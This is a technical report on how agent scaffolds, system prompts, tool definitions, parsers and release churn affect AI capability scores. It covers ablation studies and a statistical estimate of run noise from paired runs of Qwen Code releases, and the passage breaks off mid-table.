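# Versioning agent scaffolds, system prompts and tool definitions in capability evaluations

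## What a scaffold is and how it enters a capability score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as fixing bugs in a code repository or finding an obscure fact on the web. A language model cannot take most of these tests alone. It only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command, and it keeps no memory between calls. The software around the model that handles these things is called the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together make up an AI agent. The scaffold sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), lists the tools the model may use, carries out the tool calls, chooses how much of the history the model sees, and ends the run.

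An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the "harness", a common name for the scaffold, working together. Developers often change scaffolds by rewording prompts, renaming tools and repairing parsers. If a score rises between two tests and nobody recorded which scaffold each one used, the rise may come from a better model, a better scaffold, or both. Versioning a scaffold means giving each state of it an identifier, as developers already do for models and datasets, and storing that identifier with the score.

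### Three turns of a bug-fixing run

In an invented task, an agent has to repair a function in a repository, `parse_date`, that crashes on an empty string. The run below follows the loop that Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A turn here is one call to the model plus whatever the scaffold does with the reply.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
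|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first request goes out: system prompt, tool definitions, a note on permissions and the working directory, the task text | Scaffold (the benchmark supplies the task text) |
| 2 | The reply is a tool call, a structured request to run `cat src/dates.py` | Model |
| 3 | A parser reads the call and checks the tool name and arguments, and the command runs | Scaffold |
| 4 | The call and the file's contents join the history | Scaffold |
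| 5 | The longer history goes back to the model | Scaffold |
| 6 | The reply is a command that edits the function and runs the tests | Model |
| 7 | The command runs, its output joins the history, and a further request goes out | Scaffold |
| 8 | The reply is a plain message with no tool call in it | Model |
| 9 | The run ends | Scaffold |

The model decides three of the nine steps, each time responding to text the scaffold assembled. In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress that a tool call is only a proposal until the scaffold validates and dispatches it.

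Step 1 includes the tool definitions. The model never sees the code behind a tool. It sees a name, a description and a parameter schema, which lists the arguments and their types. A complete definition can be as short as this:

```json
{
  "name": "bash",
  "description": "Run one shell command in the repository and return its output and exit code.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
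      "command": {"type": "string", "description": "The command to run"},
      "timeout": {"type": "integer", "description": "Time limit in seconds"}
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

A tool's description can instruct the model as well as identify the tool. Two small open-source agents, agenix and open-agent-tools-coder, offer much the same shell tool. The definition in agenix lists `grep` and `find` among the commands to run with it. The definition in open-agent-tools-coder's *Source code for oats.tool.bash* includes an instruction never to use the shell tool to search or find files, and to use dedicated tools instead. A model that follows its instructions will work differently in the two agents, though the code that executes commands does nearly the same thing in both.

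In step 3 the scaffold has to make sense of what the model wrote. Suppose the arguments arrive with one comma too many:

```
{"command": "cat src/dates.py",}
```

JSON does not allow a comma before a closing brace. A strict parser rejects a tool call that contains one and records a failure, while a permissive parser drops the comma and recovers the command, which then runs. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a trailing comma and a misplaced quotation mark as examples of errors that end in a hard failure under one scaffold and a successful run under another. Smaller and open models are probably most at risk, because many of them lack a built-in format for tool calls and have to write the JSON in their ordinary text.

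A scaffold can also reject a malformed tool call and let the model try again. mini-SWE-agent, a bug-fixing scaffold whose core is about 100 lines of Python, does this. According to *mini-swe-agent 工具与环境*, a Chinese-language walk-through of its code, the parser rejects a reply with no tool call, a tool name other than `bash`, invalid JSON or a missing `command`. It then sends the model an error message showing the correct format. The mistake uses up an extra call instead of failing the task, and that extra call matters when the run has a cap on steps or cost.

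Stopping rules differ just as much. Codex ends its loop when the model sends a message without a tool call, such as an announcement that it has fixed `parse_date`, while mini-SWE-agent treats the same message as a format error and continues. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a mini-SWE-agent run ends only when a command's output begins with a fixed completion phrase or the run reaches its step or cost limit. For SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects, the scaffold's prompt specifies the exact command the model must use to submit its work, as the copy in *08 miniswe scaffold* shows.

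### Scaffold, harness and evaluation framework

The term "harness" comes from software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that run a program under controlled conditions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the term from there to the "evaluation harness" of machine learning, and SWE-bench still uses it for the program that runs its tasks. Later, the term also came to mean the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, distinguishes the SWE-bench harness, which wraps an agent to run it against tasks, from an agent harness, which wraps a model to make it act.

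The outer layer is the evaluation framework, such as Inspect or Harbor, which loads tasks, runs agents on them and scores the results. In the code samples in Meridian Labs' *Mini SWE Agent*, an Inspect task specifies a dataset, a scorer and a sandbox (an isolated place for the agent to work in), and uses mini-SWE-agent as its solver. Another scaffold could replace mini-SWE-agent without changing the rest of the task.

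Terminology for the inner layer is not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt, tool descriptions, parsing and context management, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. It also notes a broader use, in which "harness" means everything except the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because a running agent keeps reassembling its own prompt and tool list, so the two parts do not stay separate. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, extends "harness" further to include the environment in which the agent's code runs.

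The narrow split is of little use for evaluation, since a change in either half can change the score. "Scaffold" is best used for all the software between the model and the task: prompts, tool definitions, parser, context management, control loop and stopping rules. In most of the 2026 literature, "agent harness" means the same thing.

### Where the benchmark ends and the scaffold begins

Some differences between evaluations are deliberate. A customer-service test needs a customer-service persona in its prompt, and a coding test needs a shell. Zhu and colleagues treat these as part of the benchmark, which they divide into instructions with a success check for each, a set of tools, and an environment. The scaffold is the mechanism that presents the tools, parses the model's calls, and controls what is kept in memory and when the run stops. In the `parse_date` task, the benchmark includes the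 repository, the bug report, the tests that decide success and the agent's access to a shell, while the wording of the shell's description and the handling of a stray comma are part of the scaffold.

The line between test and scaffold is harder to draw in practice, because many benchmarks come with their own scaffold. Limits on steps and time are part of the test if the benchmark's rules set them for everyone, but part of the scaffold if each scaffold sets its own. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, treats stopping rules and output limits as part of the scaffold.

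The prompts that Zhu and colleagues catalogue differ widely in length and content. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether models call functions correctly. Its system prompt runs to about 200 words, fixes an output format, and leaves planning to the model. The prompt of smolagents, a general-purpose agent library from Hugging Face, exceeds 2,000 words. It explains the cycle of action and observation, gives four worked examples, forbids repeating a tool call with identical parameters, and instructs the model to list known and missing facts and then write a plan. A separate module revises the plan partway through. Reporting a result from either simply as the model's tool-use score credits the model with whatever the prompt contributed.

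The format of the history is less visible. smolagents stores each step as a record with separate fields for the tool calls, the observations and any error. When it converts these records into messages, it inserts keywords that flag errors and plans. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, keeps a flat list of chat messages in which errors appear as ordinary text. BFCL also feeds back raw messages, and its developers deliberately leave out prompt engineering to test the bare model. Zhu and colleagues expect a model to recover from a failed call more often under smolagents and to loop or stall more often under BFCL. This is plausible, but they give no success rates to support it.

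In long runs, the history can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum text it can take in at once. A scaffold may then cut the oldest messages, summarise them, or store them for later retrieval. Codex compacts the history automatically past a set threshold. According to Bolin, it uses an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list including an encrypted item. An evaluator who saves that item still cannot read what the model retained.

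Providers' rules force further differences in tool definitions. OpenAI's interface accepts function names of up to 64 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. Google's Gemini interface rejects certain schema keywords, such as `additionalProperties`. A parameter typed as a free-form dictionary fails at OpenAI but passes in Gemini's SDK, and a self-hosted open model may face no such checks. An evaluator who compares models across providers can trim every definition to what all the providers accept, or keep one version per provider, in which case models from different providers receive different tool definitions under the "same" scaffold.

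Zhu and colleagues also list two sources of variation outside the scaffold. One is the service that runs the model. A content filter at one provider may block a prompt that another lets through, and the blocked prompt looks like a model failure in the score. The other is a live environment. They ran an agent on three web-search questions using saved pages and then the live web, with the same model, prompts, tools and step budget. It answered all three correctly from the saved pages and none from the live web. In one case, the top search result still named the previous richest person in China. Three chosen cases can't show how often this happens, but they show that a fixed task set has to include a fixed environment.

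### The score as a function of two variables

*MedicalHarness* writes the agent loop as a short piece of mathematics. A scaffold H consists of three procedures: C builds the context, U executes actions and updates the state, and T decides when to stop. On a task x, starting from state s₀, the loop repeats the following until T ends it:

```
c_t            = C_H(s_t)                    scaffold builds the context
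a_t            ~ π_M( · | c_t)               model M produces an action
(o_t, s_{t+1}) ~ U_H( · | s_t, a_t; x)       scaffold executes and records
```

Only the middle line involves the model. Each finished run receives a score between 0 and 1. Let B(M, H) be the average score for model M under scaffold H, over a fixed set of tasks and many repetitions. Any single published score is an estimate of B(M, H) that includes run noise, the variation between repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and tasks.

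Suppose a developer reports 40% for an old model M₁ under an old scaffold H₁, and later 52% for a new model M₂ under a new scaffold H₂. The gain of 12 points splits exactly into two parts:

```
B(M₂,H₂) − B(M₁,H₁) = [B(M₂,H₁) − B(M₁,H₁)] + [B(M₂,H₂) − B(M₂,H₁)]
```

The first bracket is the effect of the new model under the old scaffold, and the second is the effect of the new scaffold on the new model. Both contain B(M₂, H₁), which nobody measured. Any value for it fits the published figures, so the 12 points could come entirely from the model, come entirely from the scaffold, or reflect a large gain from one and a loss from the other. Zhu and colleagues call this an identification problem, meaning that the data do not determine the quantity readers want. More repetitions will not help, because they only make the two measured scores more precise.

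Measuring one missing value is still not always enough. Imagine that someone fills in the whole grid (the figures are invented):

| | Scaffold H₁ | Scaffold H₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Model M₁ | 40 | 41 |
| Model M₂ | 42 | 52 |

The new model adds 2 points under H₁, which leaves 10 for the scaffold, and 11 points under H₂, which leaves 1. Nine points appear only when the new model and the new scaffold are used together, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Statisticians call this an interaction, and *MedicalHarness* includes a separate term for it alongside those for model, scaffold and repeated runs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) concludes that explaining an agent's failures requires crossed comparisons, in which several models run under several scaffolds. It observes that most benchmarks instead test fixed model-scaffold pairs and treat the scaffold as part of the setup.

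M and H also tend to change together without anyone intending it. By default, Codex loads instructions specific to the model in use, so switching the model changes part of the prompt. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *bash tool* documentation pairs Claude Sonnet 3.5 with one dated release of the tool and the Claude 4 models with a later one, and does not guarantee that old releases work with new models. An evaluator who changes only the model's name in a configuration file may therefore change the scaffold as well.

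In the extreme case, the score does not depend on the model at all. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a setting in which the scaffold made the decisions that mattered for execution and the scorer checked only the form of the answer. Seven different models submitted byte-identical payloads. B(M, H) was therefore the same for every model M and could not be used to rank them.

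A score for a model and scaffold together is enough to answer some questions. A company choosing a coding agent wants to know which product works best, and the product includes its scaffold. Problems arise when people use the same score for other purposes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites double-digit gaps for the same model under different scaffolds. It finds that people read one composite figure as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress and a guide to deployment.

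Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to compare models under one fixed scaffold, with numbered releases of its specification. They advise against using a commercial product as the scaffold because its maker has tuned it to its own model, so a rival's score would partly reflect how well the rival works with a scaffold built for another model. Fixing the scaffold prevents the effect of a new scaffold from being confused with that of a new model, but model and scaffold still interact, so they go too far in holding that the remaining score differences reflect the models themselves. In the invented grid, the gap between the models is 2 points under H₁ and 11 under H₂. Both comparisons are controlled, and a reader could reconcile them only by knowing which scaffold each evaluator had used.

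## Experiments that change one part of the scaffold

If an evaluator keeps the model and tasks fixed, changes one part of the scaffold, and the score changes by more than run-to-run noise, the scaffold change caused the difference. Work of this kind began with prompts. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar and colleagues, 2023) deals with formatting choices that don't change a prompt's meaning. In later work on tools, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* that cosmetic changes to tool definitions did little harm to most models' scores, while reorganising the same tools could take a model from a good score to almost nothing.

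In early work on tool interfaces, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent, a bug-fixing scaffold with its own commands for searching, viewing and editing files. They ran it with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and removed or replaced one feature at a time. The complete scaffold solved 18.0% of the tasks.

| Feature of SWE-agent | Replacement | Solved, % |
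|---|---|---|
| Edit command that rejects edits with syntax errors | Same command without the check | 15.0 |
| | Ordinary shell commands | 10.3 |
| Search that lists all matches together | One match at a time | 12.0 |
| | No special search command | 15.7 |
| File viewer showing 100 lines | 30 lines | 14.3 |
| | The whole file | 12.7 |
| Only the last five tool outputs kept in full | Full history | 15.0 |
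| Worked example in the prompt | None | 16.3 |

The one-at-a-time search did worse than no search command, because the agent paged through every match and used up its budget or its context window. The table has one score per setting and no error bars. For a single run of 300 tasks at 18%, run noise has a standard deviation of up to about 2.2 points, so two single runs could easily differ by 3. The 7.7-point drop from removing the edit command is well above that, but the 1.7-point drop from removing the worked example could be noise.

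Newer models seem to need such help less. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models six sets of tools for bug fixing, one of them a bare shell. Each model's success rate was broadly similar across the six sets.

### Prompt wording and format

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with only a Linux shell. It solved 11.0% of the 300 tasks with a worked example in its prompt and 7.3% without one. SWE-agent solved 18.0% with a worked example. They report in their introduction that SWE-agent leads the shell-only agent by 10.7 points, which matches the 7.3% figure. When both prompts include an example, the lead is 7.0 points, so about a third of the reported gain from the interface came with a change to the prompt.

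Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 2,748 tasks with eleven altered sets of tools, first without help and then with one sentence explaining how to write calls for each set. The sentence raised success from 36% to 64% when all the tools of a domain had been merged into one, and from 7% to 52% when the model had to look up a tool's arguments before calling it. On the other nine sets, it added at most 6 points. The effect of a line in a system prompt can therefore depend heavily on the tools it accompanies.

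### Tool set and tool definitions

A fair test of tool definitions has to leave the agent able to do exactly the same things. Liu and colleagues arranged this with a translation layer. Whatever form of call the model sees, the layer converts it into the same original action, and the researchers accepted a new set of definitions only if a reference solution still produced the same actions and the same final state. They made 32 versions this way, counting the original, and ran nine open-weight models on all of them. Some of the results for Qwen3-4B:

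| Change to the tool definitions | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 77 |
| Descriptions removed | 78 |
| Arguments listed in a different order | 78 |
| Tools split into many narrower ones | 76 |
| Tool names prefixed with their class | 70 |
| All tools of a domain merged into one | 36 |
| One action spread over several calls: open, write, commit | 28 |
| Arguments revealed only on request | 7 |

Each figure covers all 2,748 tasks. Repeating the runs with three random seeds on two of the models gave a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, so noise can't explain the large drops.

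Removing every description did not reduce this model's performance, which is surprising given how much effort developers put into writing them. The result doesn't show whether the same is true of descriptions that contain an instruction, such as the ban on searching with the shell in open-agent-tools-coder.

Among the open models, the recent Qwen3.5 models were the least affected. The scores of two closed models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points across equivalent definitions. Both did worst on versions that most open models handled better, including the one with prefixed names. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks. On BFCL, a function-calling test, merging the tools cut Qwen3-4B's score from 33% to 3% or less.

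Part of the loss occurred because the Qwen3 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 models often kept calling the old tool names after a merge, and the scaffold rejected those calls. When the researchers executed such calls anyway, success rates recovered more with the merged tools than with any other version. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of tool sets raised Qwen3-4B from 36% to 79% on the merged tools, while the same training on the original set alone raised it only to 47%. A low score under a new tool set may therefore mean that the model was not trained on similar tools.

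Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, compared two common ways of presenting tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) presents them as named functions with typed arguments, and a command-line interface presents them as text commands with flags. Both versions used the same underlying software. The researchers tested six models in three simulated environments: household chores, web shopping and school science. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% on the household tasks with commands and 20.1% with MCP, but on the shopping tasks it scored higher with MCP (64.4%) than with commands (59.5%).

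Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 pairings of model and environment and MCP in eight, with a median gap of about 4 points. Each pairing had about 111 paired episodes (2,004 in total), so a 4-point gap could easily be chance, though the 36.6-point gap is too large to be. An evaluator who switched from one interface to the other could not adjust old scores with a general correction.

A tool definition can also lower accuracy when the model doesn't use the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) compares two small vision models' performance on six sets of image questions, using plain prompts and prompts that define a crop-and-zoom tool but forbid its use. Average accuracy fell from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct-7B and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B. When the tool was enabled, Qwen3 reached 61.2%, while Qwen2.5 stayed at 42.2%.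 The paper gives only one figure per condition, and because the prompts added both a definition and a prohibition, the test doesn't separate their effects.

Fewer tools may help for the same reason. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a test by Vercel, a web-hosting company, in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100% with the same model. This was a vendor's own small test, and the citation gives neither the model nor the number of runs. Removing tools can also change what an agent is able to do, which Liu and colleagues took care to avoid.

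In contrast to these large effects, Xu and colleagues found that changing the tool set hardly affected the average success rate, though it did affect consistency. They ran each of 18 combinations of model and tool set ten times on 65 bug-fixing tasks, for a total of 11,700 runs. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the rate at which nine attempts at a task all succeeded rose from 2.0% with a bare shell to 9.4% with added commands for searching, viewing and editing. The gains for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 1 to 3 points. The average can stay the same when consistency changes, because an agent that solves every task half the time and an agent that always solves half the tasks both score 50%.

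The two sets of findings are compatible. Five of the six setups in Xu and colleagues' study kept the shell, and the sixth let the model write Python, which can do the same work. A model could therefore usually avoid using a new tool, whereas the models in the other studies had to use the interface they were given.

### Edit format and output format

Coding scaffolds differ in whether the model has to edit a file by giving a line range with new text, an exact string to replace, or a script. Bölük's February 2026 test of edit formats is often cited as an example. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists it as a roughly tenfold change on coding benchmarks with a fixed model, but gives no scores. That could be a rise from 0.5% to 5% or from 6% to 60%, which would mean very different things. The same entry lists both context format and tool definitions as what changed,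 which may be more than one part of the scaffold.

Letting the model write blocks of Python instead of separate tool calls is a more radical change of output format. Xu and colleagues found that it gave similar success with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. This reduction makes no difference to the score under a generous budget, but it probably would under a tight cap on steps or cost, because runs that used to hit the cap would finish.

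Shi and colleagues changed how a scaffold handles badly written calls. After an error, the model first commits to an action and then writes it in the required format. If it gets the format wrong, the scaffold asks it to correct the format and keep the same action, whereas an ordinary retry would let it choose a new one. Gemini-2.5-Flash gained between 0.8 and 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and interface. But the researchers recorded only four cases that called for the final correction, so most of the gain must have come from separating the choice of action from writing the call, or from chance.

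Replacing one tool may also change other parts of the scaffold. *SWE-Edit* (2026) replaces a standard string-replacement editor with a new editing tool and keeps the same shell tool. The new editing tool passes its work to two further agents, and the one that views files has its own system prompt. A record that listed only the tool's name would omit that prompt and the additional model calls.

### Context handling

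Yang and colleagues' ablations remain among the few tests that change only what the model sees of its own history. Keeping the last five tool outputs and shortening older ones scored 18.0%, against 15.0% for keeping the full history. GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 tokens, so the older outputs probably hurt performance more by distracting the model than by overflowing its context window. Again, two single runs might differ by this much by chance.

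A newer test concerns long-term memory, a file of lessons that the scaffold carries from one task to the next. It appears in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, in which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent improve the scaffold of another. Both agents used GPT-5.4. The starting scaffold had a single shell tool, and the benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In each round, the working agent attempted every task twice, a third agent analysed the failures, and the editing agent changed the scaffold's files. The system then reverted edits that did not improve results in the next round. Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The 77.0% is from the best round, and picking the highest of several noisy scores slightly overstates the improvement.

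Lin and colleagues put one improved part at a time into the starting scaffold to find the source of the gain. "Middleware" here is code that runs between the model's turns, for example to require a final check before the agent finishes.

| Scaffold | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 69.7 |
| With the new long-term memory only | 75.3 |
| With the new tools only | 73.0 |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9 |
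| With the new system prompt only | 67.4 |
| With all four | 77.0 |

The memory file held 12 lessons, such as leaving a margin when a task sets a performance target. The new system prompt had 79 lines of general working rules, and Lin and colleagues concluded that such prose does not help by itself.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. All four single-part scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks at every level of difficulty, which suggests one run per task. If so, the prompt's "regression" is a drop from an average of 62 tasks solved with the starting scaffold to 60. The standard deviation from run noise can reach 5 points for one run of 89 tasks, and only the memory result slightly exceeds that.

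### Adding effects up and carrying them over

A clean single-change experiment shows the effect of that change only for one model, on one benchmark, with the rest of the scaffold held fixed. The effects of separate changes may not add up. In Lin and colleagues' table, the three helpful parts gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but all four parts together gained 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with the memory file alone and 53.3% with the complete scaffold. Lin and colleagues attribute this to several parts all pushing the agent to re-check its work, so that it spends its turns on redundant checks. That is plausible, though the gap on the hardest tasks is only three tasks.

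Shi and colleagues tested for interactions between parts of the interface. They split each interface into how it presents tools, the reply format it requires and the feedback it returns, and tried all eight combinations at fixed points in a run. For Qwen3-14B on the shopping tasks, the interaction among all three parts changed the share of valid actions by 37.8 points, so an evaluator who measured each part separately could not have predicted their combined effect.

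An effect may also not carry over to another model. Lin and colleagues moved their finished scaffold to other models and reasoning settings without further edits. It beat the starting scaffold each time, but the gain varied more than fourfold. It was 10.1 points for deepseek-v4-flash, 6.3 for qwen-3.6-plus, 5.1 for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview, and 2.3 for GPT-5.4 itself at two other reasoning settings. On a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, although the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

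*HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, reports a wider spread in gains across models from automated edits to several parts of the scaffold at once. On household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. Weaker models had more to gain, so a better scaffold can narrow the gap between two models even if neither model changes. Tests of whole scaffolds across several models measure this effect more directly than tests that change one part.

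### Predicting which tasks an edit will break

Maintained scaffolds such as Qwen Code go through many pull requests that change their tools. Developers rarely re-run a benchmark for every edit, and instead judge that a reworded description or a repaired parser is harmless. Part of Lin and colleagues' experiment tests this kind of judgement. With each set of edits, the editing agent had to name the tasks it expected to fix and the tasks it might break, and the next round showed which tasks had changed. Precision is the share of named tasks that changed as predicted, and recall is the share of changed tasks that the agent had named.

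| Prediction, over nine rounds | Precision, % | Random guess, % | Recall, % | Random guess, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit would fix | 33.7 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 10.6 |
| Tasks the edit would break | 11.8 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 5.4 |

The agent's forecasts of fixes were about five times as good as chance, and its forecasts of breakages about twice as good. It issued 43 warnings of breakage, of which 5 came true. It missed 40 of the 45 breakages that occurred, although it had read detailed reports on the failures and written the edits itself.

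Some of those breakages were probably noise. With two attempts per task, a task can go from solved to unsolved by chance, which no forecaster could predict. But the same noise affects the forecasts of fixes, and those were much more accurate. The difference is more likely due to the fact that an edit starts from a known failure, so its author knows where it should help, while it could harm any task that used to work. These figures come from one editing agent on one benchmark, and a human maintainer might do better. Still, an author's belief that an edit is harmless is weak evidence until someone has measured how accurate such beliefs are, and it should not replace a re-run when two scores are meant to be comparable.

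Liu and colleagues reached a similar result when they tried to rank tool sets by difficulty for a given model without running any of the real tasks. Their better method checked whether the model could follow each set's calling rules on simple instructions, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the true order. Running 36 of the real tasks gave 0.72, about 100 gave 0.81, and 800 gave 0.92. But those tool sets often differed by tens of points. A sample of 100 tasks has a standard error of up to 5 points, so it can reveal an edit that severely hurts an agent's score but will usually miss one that lowers it by 2 points, and a 2-point drop is enough to reorder models with close scores.

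## One model tested across 35 releases of the same scaffold

Outside experiments, a scaffold changes when its developers publish a new version, which usually bundles many edits. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed model under 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent. The share of bugs it fixed varied between 23% and 39% without a clear trend, while the tokens it used per task rose by more than 70%. Some of the variation in the score is noise between runs, and their figures are detailed enough to estimate how much.

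### Release rates and automatic updates

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the releases of five open-source coding scaffolds from March 2025 to February 2026. For comparison, they also counted releases of two conventional programming tools, the VS Code editor and GitHub's command-line client.

| Software | Releases | Days covered | Releases per week | Commits per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 716 | 278 | 18.0 | 13.3 |
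| Codex | 518 | 293 | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 330 | 224 | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Qwen Code | 288 | 201 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| OpenHands CLI | 19 | 90 | 1.5 | 13.4 |
| VS Code | 40 | 352 | 0.8 | 421.4 |
| GitHub CLI | 33 | 362 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

VS Code's developers made more commits per day than any of the scaffold teams, but they put hundreds of commits into each release, while scaffold developers publish a release after about a dozen.

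The totals seem to include previews and nightly builds. About 44 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were neither, which is one or two a week and still fast for an evaluator comparing scores from month to month. Codex had 87 releases in December 2025 alone, so the label "Codex, December 2025" does not identify which version of the scaffold was tested.

Many users never choose which version of a scaffold they run. According to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, most command-line coding agents either update themselves or prompt the user to upgrade. In the paper's sample bug-fixing session, Qwen Code updates itself without asking for permission and displays a notice at the end. Unless an evaluator pins the version, the first and last tasks of a long benchmark run may use different versions of the scaffold.

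### How the experiment held the model fixed

The researchers ran Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the family that Qwen Code supports, on their own server, where no provider could replace or adjust it. They tested each release on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers have checked. The sample had 20 easy, 25 medium and 5 hard tasks, roughly in proportion to the full set. Each release attempted every task twice, with a ten-minute limit per attempt, for 3,500 attempts in total. A release's score is the average of its two runs.

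Each release used its own default sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The scaffold sends these settings with every request, so a new release can change them while the model's weights stay the same.

The researchers left out one release, v0.0.11, because a bug severely restricted the agent's tools. Excluding it makes sense in a study of normal development, but probably narrows the range of scores. Anyone who evaluated a model with Qwen Code while v0.0.11 was current would have tested it with that bug.

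### A flat score and a rising cost

The average score over all releases was 30.5%. The highest, 39%, came from v0.0.14, one of the earliest releases in the study, and the lowest, 23%, came partway through the series. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208, where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before. If there were no real trend, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 23% of the time (p = 0.231).

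With 35 releases, a correlation of 0.208 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so a moderate upward trend is still possible.

The trend in token use is much clearer. The rank correlation between release order and tokens per task was 0.743. The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest about 668,000. The rise was not steady, as v0.1.4 used only 217,000.

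Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the rise to a longer opening request, which grew by about 8% between the earliest and latest releases, and to newer releases taking 18% more turns. These increases compound because the scaffold resends the whole history at every turn. If a run has T turns, opens with P tokens and adds d tokens per turn, the model reads about T·P + d·T²/2 tokens in total. The reported increases would raise the first term by 27% and the second by 39%. The measured rise was 71%, so either each turn also added more text or a few very long runs pulled up the average.

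Failed tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones, so long runs were the least successful. Some of the longer runs under later releases may have failed only because the ten-minute limit cut them off, so the 35 releases could have ranked differently under a different limit.

### Estimating run noise from pairs of runs

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the score fluctuations to the scaffold because the two runs of a release agreed on 87.7% of tasks and a statistical test found no significant difference between first and second runs (p = 0.478). Neither result rules out noise. The test would detect a tendency for second runs to score higher than first runs, but not random variation in both directions. The 87.7% agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent with a 30.5% chance of solving any task on any attempt would get the same result in both runs on 58% of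 tasks.

The noise can be estimated from the agreement figure. Ben Sghaier and colleagues do not do this, so the estimates below are this report's own. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the variance of a score on a fixed set of tasks as the average per-task variance divided by the number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that attempting each task K times divides this part of the variance by K.

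If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p). Two attempts disagree when one succeeds and the other fails, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), or exactly twice the variance. The share of disagreements, D, therefore gives the noise directly. Here N is the number of tasks, 50, and K is the number of runs, 2:

```
D                      = 1 − 0.877            = 0.123
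average of p(1 − p)    = D / 2                = 0.0615
variance of a score    = 0.0615 / (N·K)       = 0.000615
standard deviation     = √0.000615            ≈ 2.5 points

standard deviation of the difference
between two releases   = √2 · 2.5             ≈ 3.5 points
```

If every task had the same 30.5% chance of success, the standard deviation of a score would be 4.6 points. The actual noise is about half that because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The formula assumes that task outcomes are independent, so it would miss noise from a fault that affected a whole run, such as an overloaded server.

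*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, found a similar amount of noise. Between two identical first attempts, 11.5% of tasks changed result with one model and 12.7% with another, compared with 12.3% for Qwen Code.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run noise directly by running 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of a single run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With Qwen Code's disagreement rate, the formula gives 1.1 points for a run of that size, within the paper's range but below its median. If Qwen Code's noise were at that median, the standard deviation for one release would be 3.4 points instead of 2.5.

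The noise remains even at temperature zero, a setting that should make the model always choose its most likely next word. Small differences in how a server rounds numbers and groups requests can change a word, which then affects everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two temperature-zero runs on a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and ended with a patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

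With these estimates, it is possible to compare the Qwen Code results with what noise alone would produce if the releases were all equally good:

| Quantity | Observed | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
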